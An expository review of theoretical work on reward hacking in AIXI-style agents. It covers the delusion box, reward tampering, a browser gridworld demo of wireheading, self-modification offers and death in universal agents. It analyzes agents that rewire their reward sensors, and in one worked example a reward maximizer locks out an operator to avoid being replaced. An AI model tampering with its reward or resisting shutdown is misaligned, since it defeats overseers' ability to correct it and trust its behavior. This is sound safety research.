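# Reward hijacking and value learning in modified AIXI agents, and what carries over to trained systems

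## AIXI and the vocabulary of reward failure

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts out ignorant of its surroundings, has unlimited computing power, and acts to collect as much reward as it can. As in reinforcement learning generally, reward is a number the agent receives along with its other input. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced AIXI in 2000. Nobody can run AIXI, but theorists study it because they can use its definition to prove, or at least argue closely, what it would do.

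Since 2011, some researchers have used AIXI to study one failure. A designer picks a reward meant to track how well an agent does a job, but a capable enough agent may find that interfering with the source of the reward yields more reward than doing the job. These researchers alter AIXI's goal, its starting assumptions or its access to its own inputs, and work out which of the resulting agents interfere.

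### The loop and the mixture of programs

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes AIXI as an agent that takes turns with its environment. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$ (such as moving a limb), and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ (such as a camera image) and a reward $r_k$. Rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent, for example, might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The exchange ends after cycle $m$, the agent's lifetime. AIXI bases each choice on the entire history of actions, observations and rewards so far. The only assumption about the environment is that some computer program could produce its observations and rewards.

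AIXI does not know which program. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from 1964, supplies the starting probabilities. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, which is a machine that can run any program, and feed it random bits. The probability that its output begins with a string $x$ is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p:\;U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. The weight $2^{-|p|}$ is just the chance that $|p|$ coin flips spell out $p$, so every extra bit halves it. A program ten bits longer than a rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight, but no program starts with zero. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, cite the result that makes this scheme attractive: on data from a computable source, if a predictor that already knows the source makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff's makes at most $E+O(\sqrt{E})$.

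AIXI considers programs that take the agent's actions as input and output observations and rewards. Theorists write $\xi$ for the weighted mixture of all these programs and call the weights the universal prior. This prior still depends on the choice of machine $U$, because program lengths depend on $U$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad choice can keep AIXI from ever learning to act well.

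### The action rule

In its simplest version AIXI picks its action in cycle $k$ by this rule:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of every program $q$ that, given the actions, outputs exactly the observations and rewards in question ($\ell(q)$ is again the length). AIXI learns only by excluding programs that disagree with the actual history. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life in one possible future. Each $\sum$ over $o$ and $r$ averages over what the environment might send back, and each $\max$ picks the best action given what the agent will have seen by then. These alternate because the agent acts and observes in turn. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best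 action instead of its value. Random environments need no separate treatment, since a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

This rule does not refer to the task. Each program outputs rewards just as it outputs camera images, and AIXI prefers whichever actions lead to high numbers in the reward part of its input.

To illustrate the arithmetic with a toy case, suppose that only three programs exist and that the agent pulls one of two levers in each of two cycles. It receives no reward in cycle 1. A lamp is then on or off, regardless of which lever the agent pulled, and the reward in cycle 2 depends on which lever it pulls in that cycle.

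| Program | Length | Weight | Lamp | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | off | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | on | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | on | 1 | 0.3 |

The weights add up to 7/16, and dividing by that total gives probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The division doesn't change which action is chosen, because it scales every action's value by the same factor. Before the lamp provides any information, the left lever has an expected reward of 4/7 + 1/7 = 5/7, about 0.71, and the right lever has 2/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 0.3, about 0.21.

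When the lamp comes on, program A no longer matches the history and drops out of the sum, so B has weight 2/3 and C has weight 1/3. Left is worth 1/3 and right is worth 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.5, so the agent pulls right.

We can also compute the value of the whole plan at the start. With probability 4/7 the lamp stays off and the left lever earns 1; with probability 3/7 the lamp comes on and the right lever earns 0.5 on average. The expected reward is about 0.79, compared with 0.71 for choosing the left lever in advance. The difference is the value of the observation, which the alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ take into account.

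### Incomputable, and useful anyway

No algorithm can carry out this calculation when every program is a candidate for the sum. Deciding whether a program belongs in the sum is the halting problem, because it requires knowing whether the program will ever output the history. A program that has produced nothing for a billion steps may still output it on the next. Running more programs for longer raises the total towards the true weight, but there is no way to tell how large the remaining gap is.

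Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI is "only limit-computable", which means that some algorithm could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, without signaling when it has. Leike and Hutter later showed that the standard version, with an infinite lifetime and discounted rewards, is not even limit-computable. Two actions may have exactly the same value, and detecting an exact tie is harder than approximating the two values. The usual definition of value also conditions on surviving forever, which makes the problem harder still. The agent becomes limit-computable again if it may choose an action within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best and value is defined recursively. For the finite-lifetime rule above, their results leave open whether exactly optimal choice is limit-computable, since their best upper bound is one level higher.

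AIXI cannot be built, but it is still a good test case for studying goals. When an ordinary system misbehaves, the cause may be poor learning or shallow planning. Those explanations are less likely for AIXI, so the problem is more likely to be in its goal or its prior. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau make a similar point in a footnote to *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the 2011 paper that opened this line of work. They observe that only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and that this guarantee helps in discussing the limits of computable agents.

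Hutter argues that a completely formal agent turns vague questions about superintelligence into mathematical ones. One of his examples is whether a robot with an AIXI brain would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system. He tentatively answers "Likely no, since long-term reward would be small (death)", and then refers the reader to Ring and Orseau, who reach a less reassuring conclusion.

Interest in AIXI has outlasted the rise of deep learning. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat it as the formal upper bound on machine intelligence, though Hutter and Orseau are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent endorsement. They mean that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Some other agent may still do better in any particular environment. They concede that modern AI owes little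 to the theory, and that the average over all computable worlds may be the wrong yardstick for systems that have to work in this one. They also note that AIXI is incomputable and so does not belong to its own class of possible environments, which means it cannot represent itself as part of the world. They credit *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* with addressing this gap.

They remark that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so anyone applying results about it to language models should compare it to an architecture together with its training procedure. A trained model is comparable only to an AIXI that has already learned from the same data.

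### An agent with replaceable parts

Most results on reward failure concern relatives of AIXI, and Ring and Orseau give a template that covers many of them. For a history $h$ and a decision at time $t$, the agent takes the action with the highest $v_t(ha)$, where

$$v_t(ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}v_t(ha)$$

The utility function $u$ scores any history. The horizon function $w(t,k)$ sets how much the score at step $k$ counts for a decision at time $t$. The prior $\rho$ gives each program its starting probability. AIXI is the case in which $u$ reads off the latest reward, $w$ is 1 for a fixed number of coming steps, and $\rho$ is Solomonoff's $2^{-\text{length}}$. Any agent on this pattern with a prior over all computable environments is a universal agent, whatever its goal. The paper compares four, which differ only in $u$ and $w$:

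| Agent | Utility of a history | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the latest reward | the next $m$, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the moment the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | all, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 after a correct prediction of the next input, otherwise 0 | the next $m$, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, which rises as the history rules out more programs | only the one $m$ steps ahead |

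The same paper also adds a survival agent, which gets its utility from keeping its own code intact. Later proposals also mostly replace one of these parts. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to any continuous utility function over entire histories and prove that an optimal policy exists. One difficulty is that some programs in the mixture stop producing output at a finite time. This can be interpreted as the agent's death, in which case the cut-off history needs its own utility, or as ignorance of what comes next. Their motive is partly safety. They suggest that a reward maximizer would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever form of reward the creators chose, so a goal that users can specify directly is worth having.

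In Ring and Orseau's template, though, $u$ depends only on the history, which contains only the agent's inputs and actions. A goal about the world therefore becomes a goal about how the observations look. So a delusion box, their name for a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them, is a problem for other agents as well as reward maximizers.

### A chess agent and its sensor

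People casually use "reward" for several things that can differ in value. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) separates them using the example of a chess-playing agent. The agent's actions lead to a state $s$ of the world, which includes both the board and the agent's reward sensor. A judge looks at the state and issues an inner reward $\check r=u^*(s)$, where $u^*$ is the true utility function. The inner reward is 1 if the agent has won, −1 if it has lost, and 0 otherwise. The agent sees only the observed reward $r=d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$ describes any change to the signal before it reaches the agent. If the sensor works, $r=\check r$. If the agent has rewired the sensor to report 1, then $r=1$ regardless of the board position.

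In their one-move version of the problem, a reinforcement-learning agent and a utility agent rank an action $a$ by

$$V^{\mathrm{RL}}(a)=\mathbb{E}_B[\,r\mid a\,] \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_u(a)=\mathbb{E}_B[\,u(s)\mid a\,]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_B$ is an average weighted by the agent's beliefs $B$ about what the action will lead to. The first agent averages what its sensor will report, the second how good the resulting state will be. Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Say that honest play wins with probability 0.7 and loses otherwise, and that rewiring the sensor always works but uses up the clock and loses the game. Honest play is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to both agents. Rewiring is worth 1 to the reinforcement-learning agent and −1 to an agent with the true utility function. They have the same beliefs and the same skill, and they choose opposite actions.

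An agent's reward can also fail to match the intended task when its sensor works correctly. Presumably the designers want good chess. Suppose that a sloppy judge awards the win whenever the opponent stops replying, and that the agent finds a move that crashes the opposing program. The agent scores 1, and its sensor has reported the judge's decision correctly. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the intended task, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. They question the textbook reinforcement learning assumption that the designer can assign rewards so that maximizing them completes the task.

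### Tampering and hacking

Crashing the opponent and rewiring the sensor are both reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Only the rewiring is reward tampering, because Everitt and colleagues reserve that term for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. Users of a reward function assume certain conditions, such as that the agent will not alter the function's source code or any feedback that trains it. An agent that violates such a condition has tampered with the function. An agent can also tamper by leaving the function intact and falsifying its input, for example by holding a photograph of a won position in front of the judge's camera. Tampering is also called wireheading or reward hijacking, though usage varies. "Corrupted reward" is broader than tampering because it covers any observed reward that differs from the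 true one, even if the cause is a loose wire rather than the agent.

Ring and Orseau give a simple example of hacking without tampering. A robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, in the hope that it will explore, will soon discover that driving in circles is optimal. As an example of tampering, Everitt and colleagues cite a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves in the game. In their hypothetical case, a capable agent uses the bug to set its own score.

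The line between tampering with the reward process and gaming a measure isn't always sharp. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to get more likes. They count this as tampering if the hypothesis is true and the intended task is to serve useful content, because the users' reactions are part of the reward process. Someone who sees likes as merely a poor measure of usefulness could also call it gaming the measure.

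The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. A stricter judge would fix the case of the crashed opponent but not that of the rewired sensor, where the agent receives a reward of 1 whatever the judge decides.

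## Why a reward maximizer uses the delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalized the rewired sensor to work out which of their agents would use it. They split the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the ordinary world, where the designers want the agent to do its job. The delusion box sits between that world and the agent, and everything the agent observes passes through it.

### The box

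In each cycle the agent outputs a pair, $a_t=\langle d_t,a^e_t\rangle$. The second part is an ordinary action, such as a chess move. The first part is a computer program. The inner environment responds to the move with an observation $o^e_t$, the box runs the program on that observation, and the agent receives the result:

$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box runs a program that changes nothing, but the agent can replace it at any step. A reward maximizer's observation is itself a pair $\langle\tilde o,r\rangle$, where $r$ is a reward between 0 and 1 and $\tilde o$ is everything else. A very short program is therefore enough:

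$$\langle\tilde o,r\rangle\mapsto\langle\tilde o,1\rangle$$

A chess agent that ran this program would still see the board accurately, including lost positions, but it would receive a reward of 1 for every position.

Adding the box doesn't require changing AIXI's definition. The box and the inner environment together form one computable environment, so the mixture already includes programs that describe it. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts and has to learn this from its history. Ring and Orseau intend the box to stand for any shortcut that gives a real agent control over its own input, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward.

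### The threshold

Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step it expects to earn from the environment if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. Measuring value as average reward per step is simplest, because the number of steps multiplies both sides of the comparison equally.

If the box exists, an agent that uses it gets a reward of 1 at every step. If the box doesn't exist, the agent still gets at least 0. Using the box is therefore worth at least $P$.

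If the box exists, honest play earns $\bar r$. If it doesn't, Ring and Orseau generously assume honest play earns the maximum reward of 1. Honest play is therefore worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$.

The agent is certain to prefer the box once the lowest value of using it exceeds the highest value of honest play:

$$P>P\bar r+(1-P)\;\Longleftrightarrow\;P(2-\bar r)>1\;\Longleftrightarrow\;P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

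With $\bar r=0.5$ the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. With $\bar r=0.9$ it is 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

The threshold rises with honest reward because an agent that already earns more has less to gain from the box. Using the box gains the agent $1-\bar r$ over honest play if the box exists, but loses it up to 1 if it doesn't. An agent that already earns 0.9 can gain only 0.1, so it needs odds of ten to one that the box exists before it risks losing 1.

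| Average honest reward | Gain if the box exists | Loss if it doesn't | Odds needed | Threshold for $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 |

Giving an agent more reward for honest behavior only briefly delays its use of the box. Suppose the agent starts out 1% confident that the box exists, and each new piece of evidence is twice as likely in a world with a box as in one without. An agent that earns 0.5 crosses its threshold after eight pieces of evidence, one that earns 0.9 after ten, and one that earns 0.99 after fourteen. If the evidence keeps coming, only a perfect honest reward removes the incentive to use the box.

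The formula gives the latest point at which the agent will switch, but the agent may switch much earlier. If honest play earns $\bar r$ whether or not the box exists, the threshold falls to $\bar r$, which is 0.5 and 0.9 in the two worked cases. The agent may also be able to try the box without risking any reward, since each action contains both a program and a move. If the program does nothing in a world without a box, the agent can send it and still make its best honest move. Any probability above zero is then enough, because sending the program loses no reward and might work.

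Ring and Orseau add in a footnote that a Gödel machine would not prevent the agent from using the box. A Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility. That requirement would not rule out the box, because using the box does raise utility as measured by the agent's own utility function.

### Agents without a reward signal

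The goal-seeking agent also uses the box, since it judges from its observations whether it has reached its goal. For example, if a robot's goal is met when its camera shows a parcel at the depot, the robot can either deliver the parcel or program the box to show it that image.

Suppose that the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal takes $n$ steps to display, and that the honest route takes $l$ steps. This agent counts each step half as much as the one before. Faking the goal is worth at least $P\cdot 2^{-n}$ and honest work at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent uses the box no later than when

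$$P>2^{\,n-l}$$

If the robot needs three pictures and the delivery takes ten steps, the threshold is $2^{-7}$, or about 0.008, so a robot that is only 1% confident that the box will work will try it. The threshold is this low because the agent values reaching the goal now 128 times as much as reaching it seven steps later. If the honest route is as short as the fake one, the threshold is 1 and the agent has no reason to cheat under this argument.

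Ring and Orseau's argument about the prediction-seeking agent starts from a bound on its wrong predictions. With two possible observations, the agent predicts the one backed by at least half the total weight of the programs consistent with its observations so far, so every wrong prediction excludes at least half of that weight. The agent can therefore make only about $-\log_2\rho(q)$ errors before it settles on the true environment $q$.

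The environments that contain a box have more total weight than the true environment alone, so the agent needs fewer errors to conclude that there is a box than to learn what the world behind it is like. For example, if box environments have a total weight of 1/16 and the true environment has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the agent needs about four errors to conclude that there is a box, but could need about a thousand to learn the whole world. Once the agent gives box environments more than half of the remaining weight, it programs the box to output something predictable, such as an endless string of zeros, and avoids the errors it would have made while learning the rest.

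The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one of the four compared that does not use the box constantly, because it would learn little about the world from inputs it wrote itself.

People often compare this behavior to addiction. The online discussion *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games* describes experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry in their brains, and pressed it even to the exclusion of eating. Ring and Orseau point out that their reward maximizer overwrites only one number, so it can still reason and receive accurate information about the world, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves by replacing what they see. They think these two agents resemble human drug users more closely. But the reward maximizer may be more worrying for anyone who hopes to switch the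 agent off or repair it, because it can anticipate the attempt.

### What the argument takes for granted

Ring and Orseau mostly call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments" instead of claiming theorems, though they say they give proofs where possible. The threshold for the reward maximizer follows from its premises by a short piece of algebra. The argument about the prediction-seeking agent is less rigorous, because they compare numbers of errors but never calculate what the agent would gain by blinding itself rather than continuing to learn. That gain might be small if the agent had already learned most of what there was to know.

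All three arguments also apply only to an agent that has come to believe in the box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make $P$ "as high as needed". They expect learning agents to end up behaving like agents that knew the environment from the start, but AIXI isn't guaranteed to do so. Orseau showed in 2010 that it doesn't explore enough to become optimal in the long run. Aslanides (2016) lists this among AIXI's flaws in *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis that implements AIXI and several variants in JavaScript.

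Some starting probabilities can also keep an agent from exploring. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes choices of universal Turing machine that cause AIXI to misbehave drastically. Aslanides built a small version of one such case. His agent believes that the neighboring squares are probably traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever, while it loses 1 point per step by waiting in the corner. There are no traps, but the agent never moves and so never finds out. An agent with similar beliefs about whatever leads to the delusion box would never learn to use it.

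That would be a poor safety measure, since an agent that explores too little to find the box might also explore too little to do its job. But it does make the result conditional, because Ring and Orseau show what the agent does once it believes the box exists and assume the process that leads it to that belief. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's later version of the argument includes an explicit premise about how much reward the agent gives up to run the necessary experiments.

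The box is also free to use. It works at every step and doesn't wear out, and the inner environment can't read the program the agent sends to it. Nobody in that world can therefore inspect the program and punish the agent for it. Suppose instead that running the box has a cost, so that it yields only $1-c$ per step. The same algebra then gives

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r-c}$$

With $\bar r=0.5$ and $c=0.1$, the threshold rises from 0.67 to about 0.71, which hardly matters. With $\bar r=0.9$ and the same penalty, it rises to 1, because the box then yields no more reward than honest work. A small penalty can therefore deter an agent that already gets high reward, provided the agent can't find a way around it.

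Hutter's tentative view that AIXI wouldn't hack its reward depends on hacking leading to the agent's death. Ring and Orseau acknowledge that the agents in this part of their paper are immortal and have nothing to lose. When Ring and Orseau make the agents mortal, the reward maximizer still uses the box, and under certain conditions it behaves just like a survival agent.

A reward maximizer uses the delusion box mainly because its reward arrives as part of the observation, which the box controls. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining utility over the agent's model of the environment instead, though this requires the model to be accurate.

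Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, attacked this premise seven years before Ring and Orseau's paper. In the mailing-list post *Re: Structure of AI*, Yudkowsky (2004) objected that "a reward channel riveted to the input channel" was broken for Friendly AI, his term for AI that is safe for people. He predicted that AIXI, if built, would either destroy itself or kill its user. The reference page on the delusion box at LessWrong, a discussion forum, credits him with the earlier argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. In the later *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he says a careful reader can see this in AIXI's equations.

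Ring and Orseau added a model for calculating when the agent will switch, and showed that the problem extends to agents with no reward channel.

### A gridworld with the shortcut built in

Aslanides also turned the argument into a program that runs in a web browser. His agent is supposed to find a reward dispenser in a gridworld, a small maze of square tiles. The agent is a scaled-down AIXI. It considers a limited set of possible gridworlds instead of all computable environments, and it chooses actions by sampling possible futures up to six steps ahead.

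For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added one tile. An agent that steps on it can modify its own sensors so that every later observation carries the largest feasible reward. In JavaScript, this is the constant MAX_SAFE_INTEGER, or about $10^{16}$. The penalties in his demonstration with the imaginary traps were only 1 and 5 points per step.

The agent first searches the maze for the dispenser as usual. Once the special tile is within six steps, it stops searching and goes straight to the tile. After the modification, every action earns the maximum reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another and does nothing useful from then on.

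The demonstration shows that even an agent with a short planning horizon and a crude approximation of the best plan will take over its reward signal, so the behavior doesn't depend on unlimited computing power. This result wasn't guaranteed, because in other experiments in the thesis the same kind of planner failed to find even the ordinary dispenser when it had too few samples.

The demonstration is much weaker evidence of how often an agent would discover such a shortcut. The agent heads for the tile before ever stepping on it, so its model must already predict what the tile does. In Ring and Orseau's terms, Aslanides has supplied the belief in the box, the most doubtful premise of the original argument. He presents the run as an illustration and writes that wireheading is "almost by definition" the most rational course for a reward-maximizing agent.

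The hijacked reward is also too large for the demonstration to test the confidence threshold. Ring and Orseau cap all rewards at 1, which is why their agent needs to be fairly confident that the box will work before it gives up a high honest reward. If honest play could earn at most 1 per step and the box gave $10^{16}$, a probability of about one in ten quadrillion would be enough. A closer test would cap the hijacked reward at the best honest reward and make the agent learn what the tile does. It could then vary the honest reward and measure how confident the agent was when it switched. In Aslanides's version, only a short planning horizon keeps the agent from seeking the tile, since it doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a tile seven steps away.

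## Survival and death in universal agents

Unlike the immortal agents in the delusion-box argument, a real agent runs on hardware in the world it acts on, where people and other programs may be able to read and change its code. Ring and Orseau add this possibility in the second half of their paper.

### The simpleton offer

In a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the environment read the agent's code, but only the agent could change it. They introduced an offer, the Simpleton Gambit, to test which agents would modify themselves to their own detriment.

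In the version on LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* page, the agent can get the most reward only by turning itself into a program that repeats a default action forever. A utility maximizer accepts, because it values its intelligence only as a means to utility and would get less utility by keeping it.

The agent may be wrong about the offer. Suppose it receives a reward of 0.5 per step now, and becoming a simpleton would give it 1 per step from then on if the offer is genuine and 0.1 if it is false. If the agent thinks the offer is genuine with probability $p$, its expected reward per step from accepting is $p+0.1(1-p)$, which exceeds 0.5 once $p$ is above about 0.44. An agent that is barely half sure will therefore accept, and if it is wrong it can't undo the change, because a simpleton can only take its default action.

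*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the option to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of doing so and judges them by its current utility function.

### When the environment can write the code

In Ring and Orseau's fuller model, the agent's code sits in the inner environment and an infinitely fast computer outside that environment runs it. In each cycle the code outputs a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action and a proposed next version of itself. The environment returns an observation $o''$ and the code $c$ that will actually run next, which may not be the version the agent proposed. The value of an action becomes

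$$v_t(h,a)=\sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\big[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t(h',c(h'))\,\big]$$

where $h'$ is the history after the new observation. The original template had a $\max$ at the end, which assumed that the agent would still be there to choose the best next action. Here the next action is $c(h')$, whatever the code then in place would choose. An agent that expects to become a simpleton therefore counts only what a simpleton would earn.

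The survival agent is the simplest agent whose utility depends on its own survival. Its utility is 1 at each step where its code is still the original $c_0$ and 0 otherwise, and it weights the next $m$ steps equally. Learning about the world can help it avoid dangers, but it explores only as far as it expects to be safe, and in some environments it stops exploring altogether.

Ring and Orseau give the example of an environment with two actions. Action 1 is safe, while action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step, after which the environment restores it. The agent can learn from this temporary death, and once it is confident enough that action 0 is harmful, it never tries that action again.

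For instance, suppose an agent that looks ten steps ahead is 99% confident that action 0 will lose it one step, and sees a 1% chance that the action will reveal a threat and save it five steps. Trying action 0 has an expected loss of 0.99 steps and an expected gain of 0.05, so the agent avoids it. If action 0 stops being harmful after the agent's last attempt, the agent never finds out. It may also miss information that would have helped it survive, which is its goal.

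### Why reward maximization becomes survival

Ring and Orseau's claim that a reward maximizer with a delusion box behaves just like a survival agent rests on a special case with two assumptions. The first is that the agent's code can only be the original or a particular simpleton. The simpleton always takes the same action, keeps itself as its successor and sets the delusion box to output 0. The second is that the box doesn't have to hide anything from the original agent, because everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, still reaches the agent in the part of the observation that the box leaves unchanged.

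An optimal reward maximizer sets the box to give a reward of 1 whenever its original code is running. The reward is 0 when the simpleton is running, so the agent's total reward equals the number of steps its original code survives. Both agents also look equally far ahead, so they prefer the same plans.

Suppose an operator will install the simpleton after three steps unless the agent locks the operator out. With a ten-step horizon, the agent expects a reward of 3 if it does nothing and 10 if it locks the operator out. Damage to its intended task doesn't affect the calculation, because the box supplies the same reward whether or not the agent does the task.

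The reward maximizer matches the survival agent almost exactly. Ring and Orseau define the survival agent's utility by the code returned at the end of a step, but their argument uses the code that ran during the step. The reward maximizer therefore looks one step less far ahead when planning for survival, which hardly matters when the horizon is long.

A more serious limitation is that the simpleton gets no reward. If the replacement code set the box to 1 instead, and nothing threatened it afterwards, the reward maximizer would have no reason to resist the operator, but the survival agent still would. A reward maximizer would also accept a good enough simpleton offer that a survival agent would refuse. The reward maximizer protects its code only because, in this special case, that is the only way to keep getting reward.

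Ring and Orseau's argument covers optimal agents that already know their environment. They think it reasonable to assume that learning agents will behave similarly and match optimal agents in the limit, but they don't prove this. Their own example of a survival agent that stops exploring gives reason for doubt, because such an agent may never learn which actions are safest.

The second assumption explains why the other agents are harder to classify. A goal-seeking agent that blinds itself to fake its goal can't see threats coming. Ring and Orseau expect it either to pursue the goal honestly or to find a safe state before using the box, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A prediction-seeking agent has a similar problem, because the information it needs to stay alive also causes prediction errors. The equivalence fails for a knowledge-seeking agent, since staying intact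 is necessary but not sufficient for learning.

### Death as missing probability

Ring and Orseau's agent continues to exchange actions and observations with its environment after it becomes a simpleton. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies a more final kind of death, in which the environment stops sending observations and rewards. The agent acts only in response to new input, so it can't act again.

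AIXI's mixture already includes environments like this, because some of its programs stop producing output. The probabilities AIXI gives to the possible next inputs can therefore add up to less than 1. A probability distribution with such a shortfall is called a semimeasure, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_e\nu(e\mid ha)$$

Here $\nu$ is the environment and $e$ is the next observation and reward. If $e$ has only two possible values, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is the probability that the agent dies.

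"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that a value maximizer behaves exactly as if death moved it to a permanent state with a reward of 0, because such a state adds only zeros to the sum of future rewards. Death therefore has a value of 0, even though AIXI's definition doesn't explicitly assign it one.

Wyeth and Hutter give a simple example. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the interaction has a 1/2 chance of ending before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$.

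| Step | Weight | Safe policy adds | Chance of surviving the risky policy | Risky policy adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| All steps | 1 | 1 | | 2/3 |

The entries in the risky column shrink by a factor of four at each step, because both the weight and the chance of survival halve. Their total is $\tfrac12/(1-\tfrac14)=2/3$, so the agent prefers the safe policy. The two policies are equal in the first step, and the risky one has a lower total only because the agent is less likely to be alive later.

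### How subtracting a constant leads to suicide

Subtracting the same number from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, because every policy loses the same amount. That is no longer true when policies differ in how long the agent lives. If $T$ is the expected total weight of the steps the agent survives, subtracting $c$ from each reward changes a policy's value from $V$ to

$$V-cT$$

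In the example, $T$ is 1 for the safe policy and 1/3 for the risky one, so the risky policy loses only a third as much. The table below adds a third action, which kills the agent for certain and is always worth 0.

| Subtracted from each reward | Safe policy | Risky policy | Certain death | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | Safe |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Safe or risky |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.17 | 0 | Risky |
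| 3 | −2 | −0.33 | 0 | Certain death |

Martin and colleagues prove results for two extreme cases, both for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a value above 0, the agent avoids certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. In the example, behavior also changes between these extremes, as the agent starts risking death once $c$ exceeds 0.5, even though both rewards may still be positive.

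Hutter's suggestion that fear of death would keep AIXI from hacking its reward therefore depends on where the designers put zero in the reward range. They can avoid this dependence by adding an explicit death state to the model and choosing that state's reward.

Martin and colleagues suggest that the effect could serve as a tripwire, a safeguard that stops an AI before it becomes dangerously capable. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became competent enough, and its designers wouldn't have to specify a forbidden condition that a clever agent might get around. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that designing a relatively safe way for it to die is a significant challenge.

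A delusion box could also disable the tripwire. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the agent could use the box to set its reward to 0 forever, which has the same value as death. Death is the better option only if the highest possible reward is below 0.

### What a survivor learns

AIXI must also estimate its risk of death, but it can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues compare the true, risky environment with a safe one that gives the same inputs in the same proportions but never ends the interaction. The safe environment assigns at least as high a probability to each step AIXI survives, so the odds of the risky environment relative to the safe one can only fall or stay the same.

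Suppose an agent starts out thinking that action 2 in Wyeth and Hutter's example is equally likely to be risky or safe. The action is worth 2/3 in the risky world and 2 in the safe one. The average is above 1, so the agent tries it. Each time the agent survives, the odds of the risky world halve, and after ten survivals they are 1 to 1,024. The agent then puts its chance of dying on the next attempt at about 0.05%, but if the world is in fact risky, the true chance is still 50%.

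As long as AIXI survives, its estimated chance of death on the path it follows goes to 0, but it can still believe that other actions would kill it. An agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence that jumping is safe, so false confidence comes from taking risks and surviving them.

### Missing probability as ignorance

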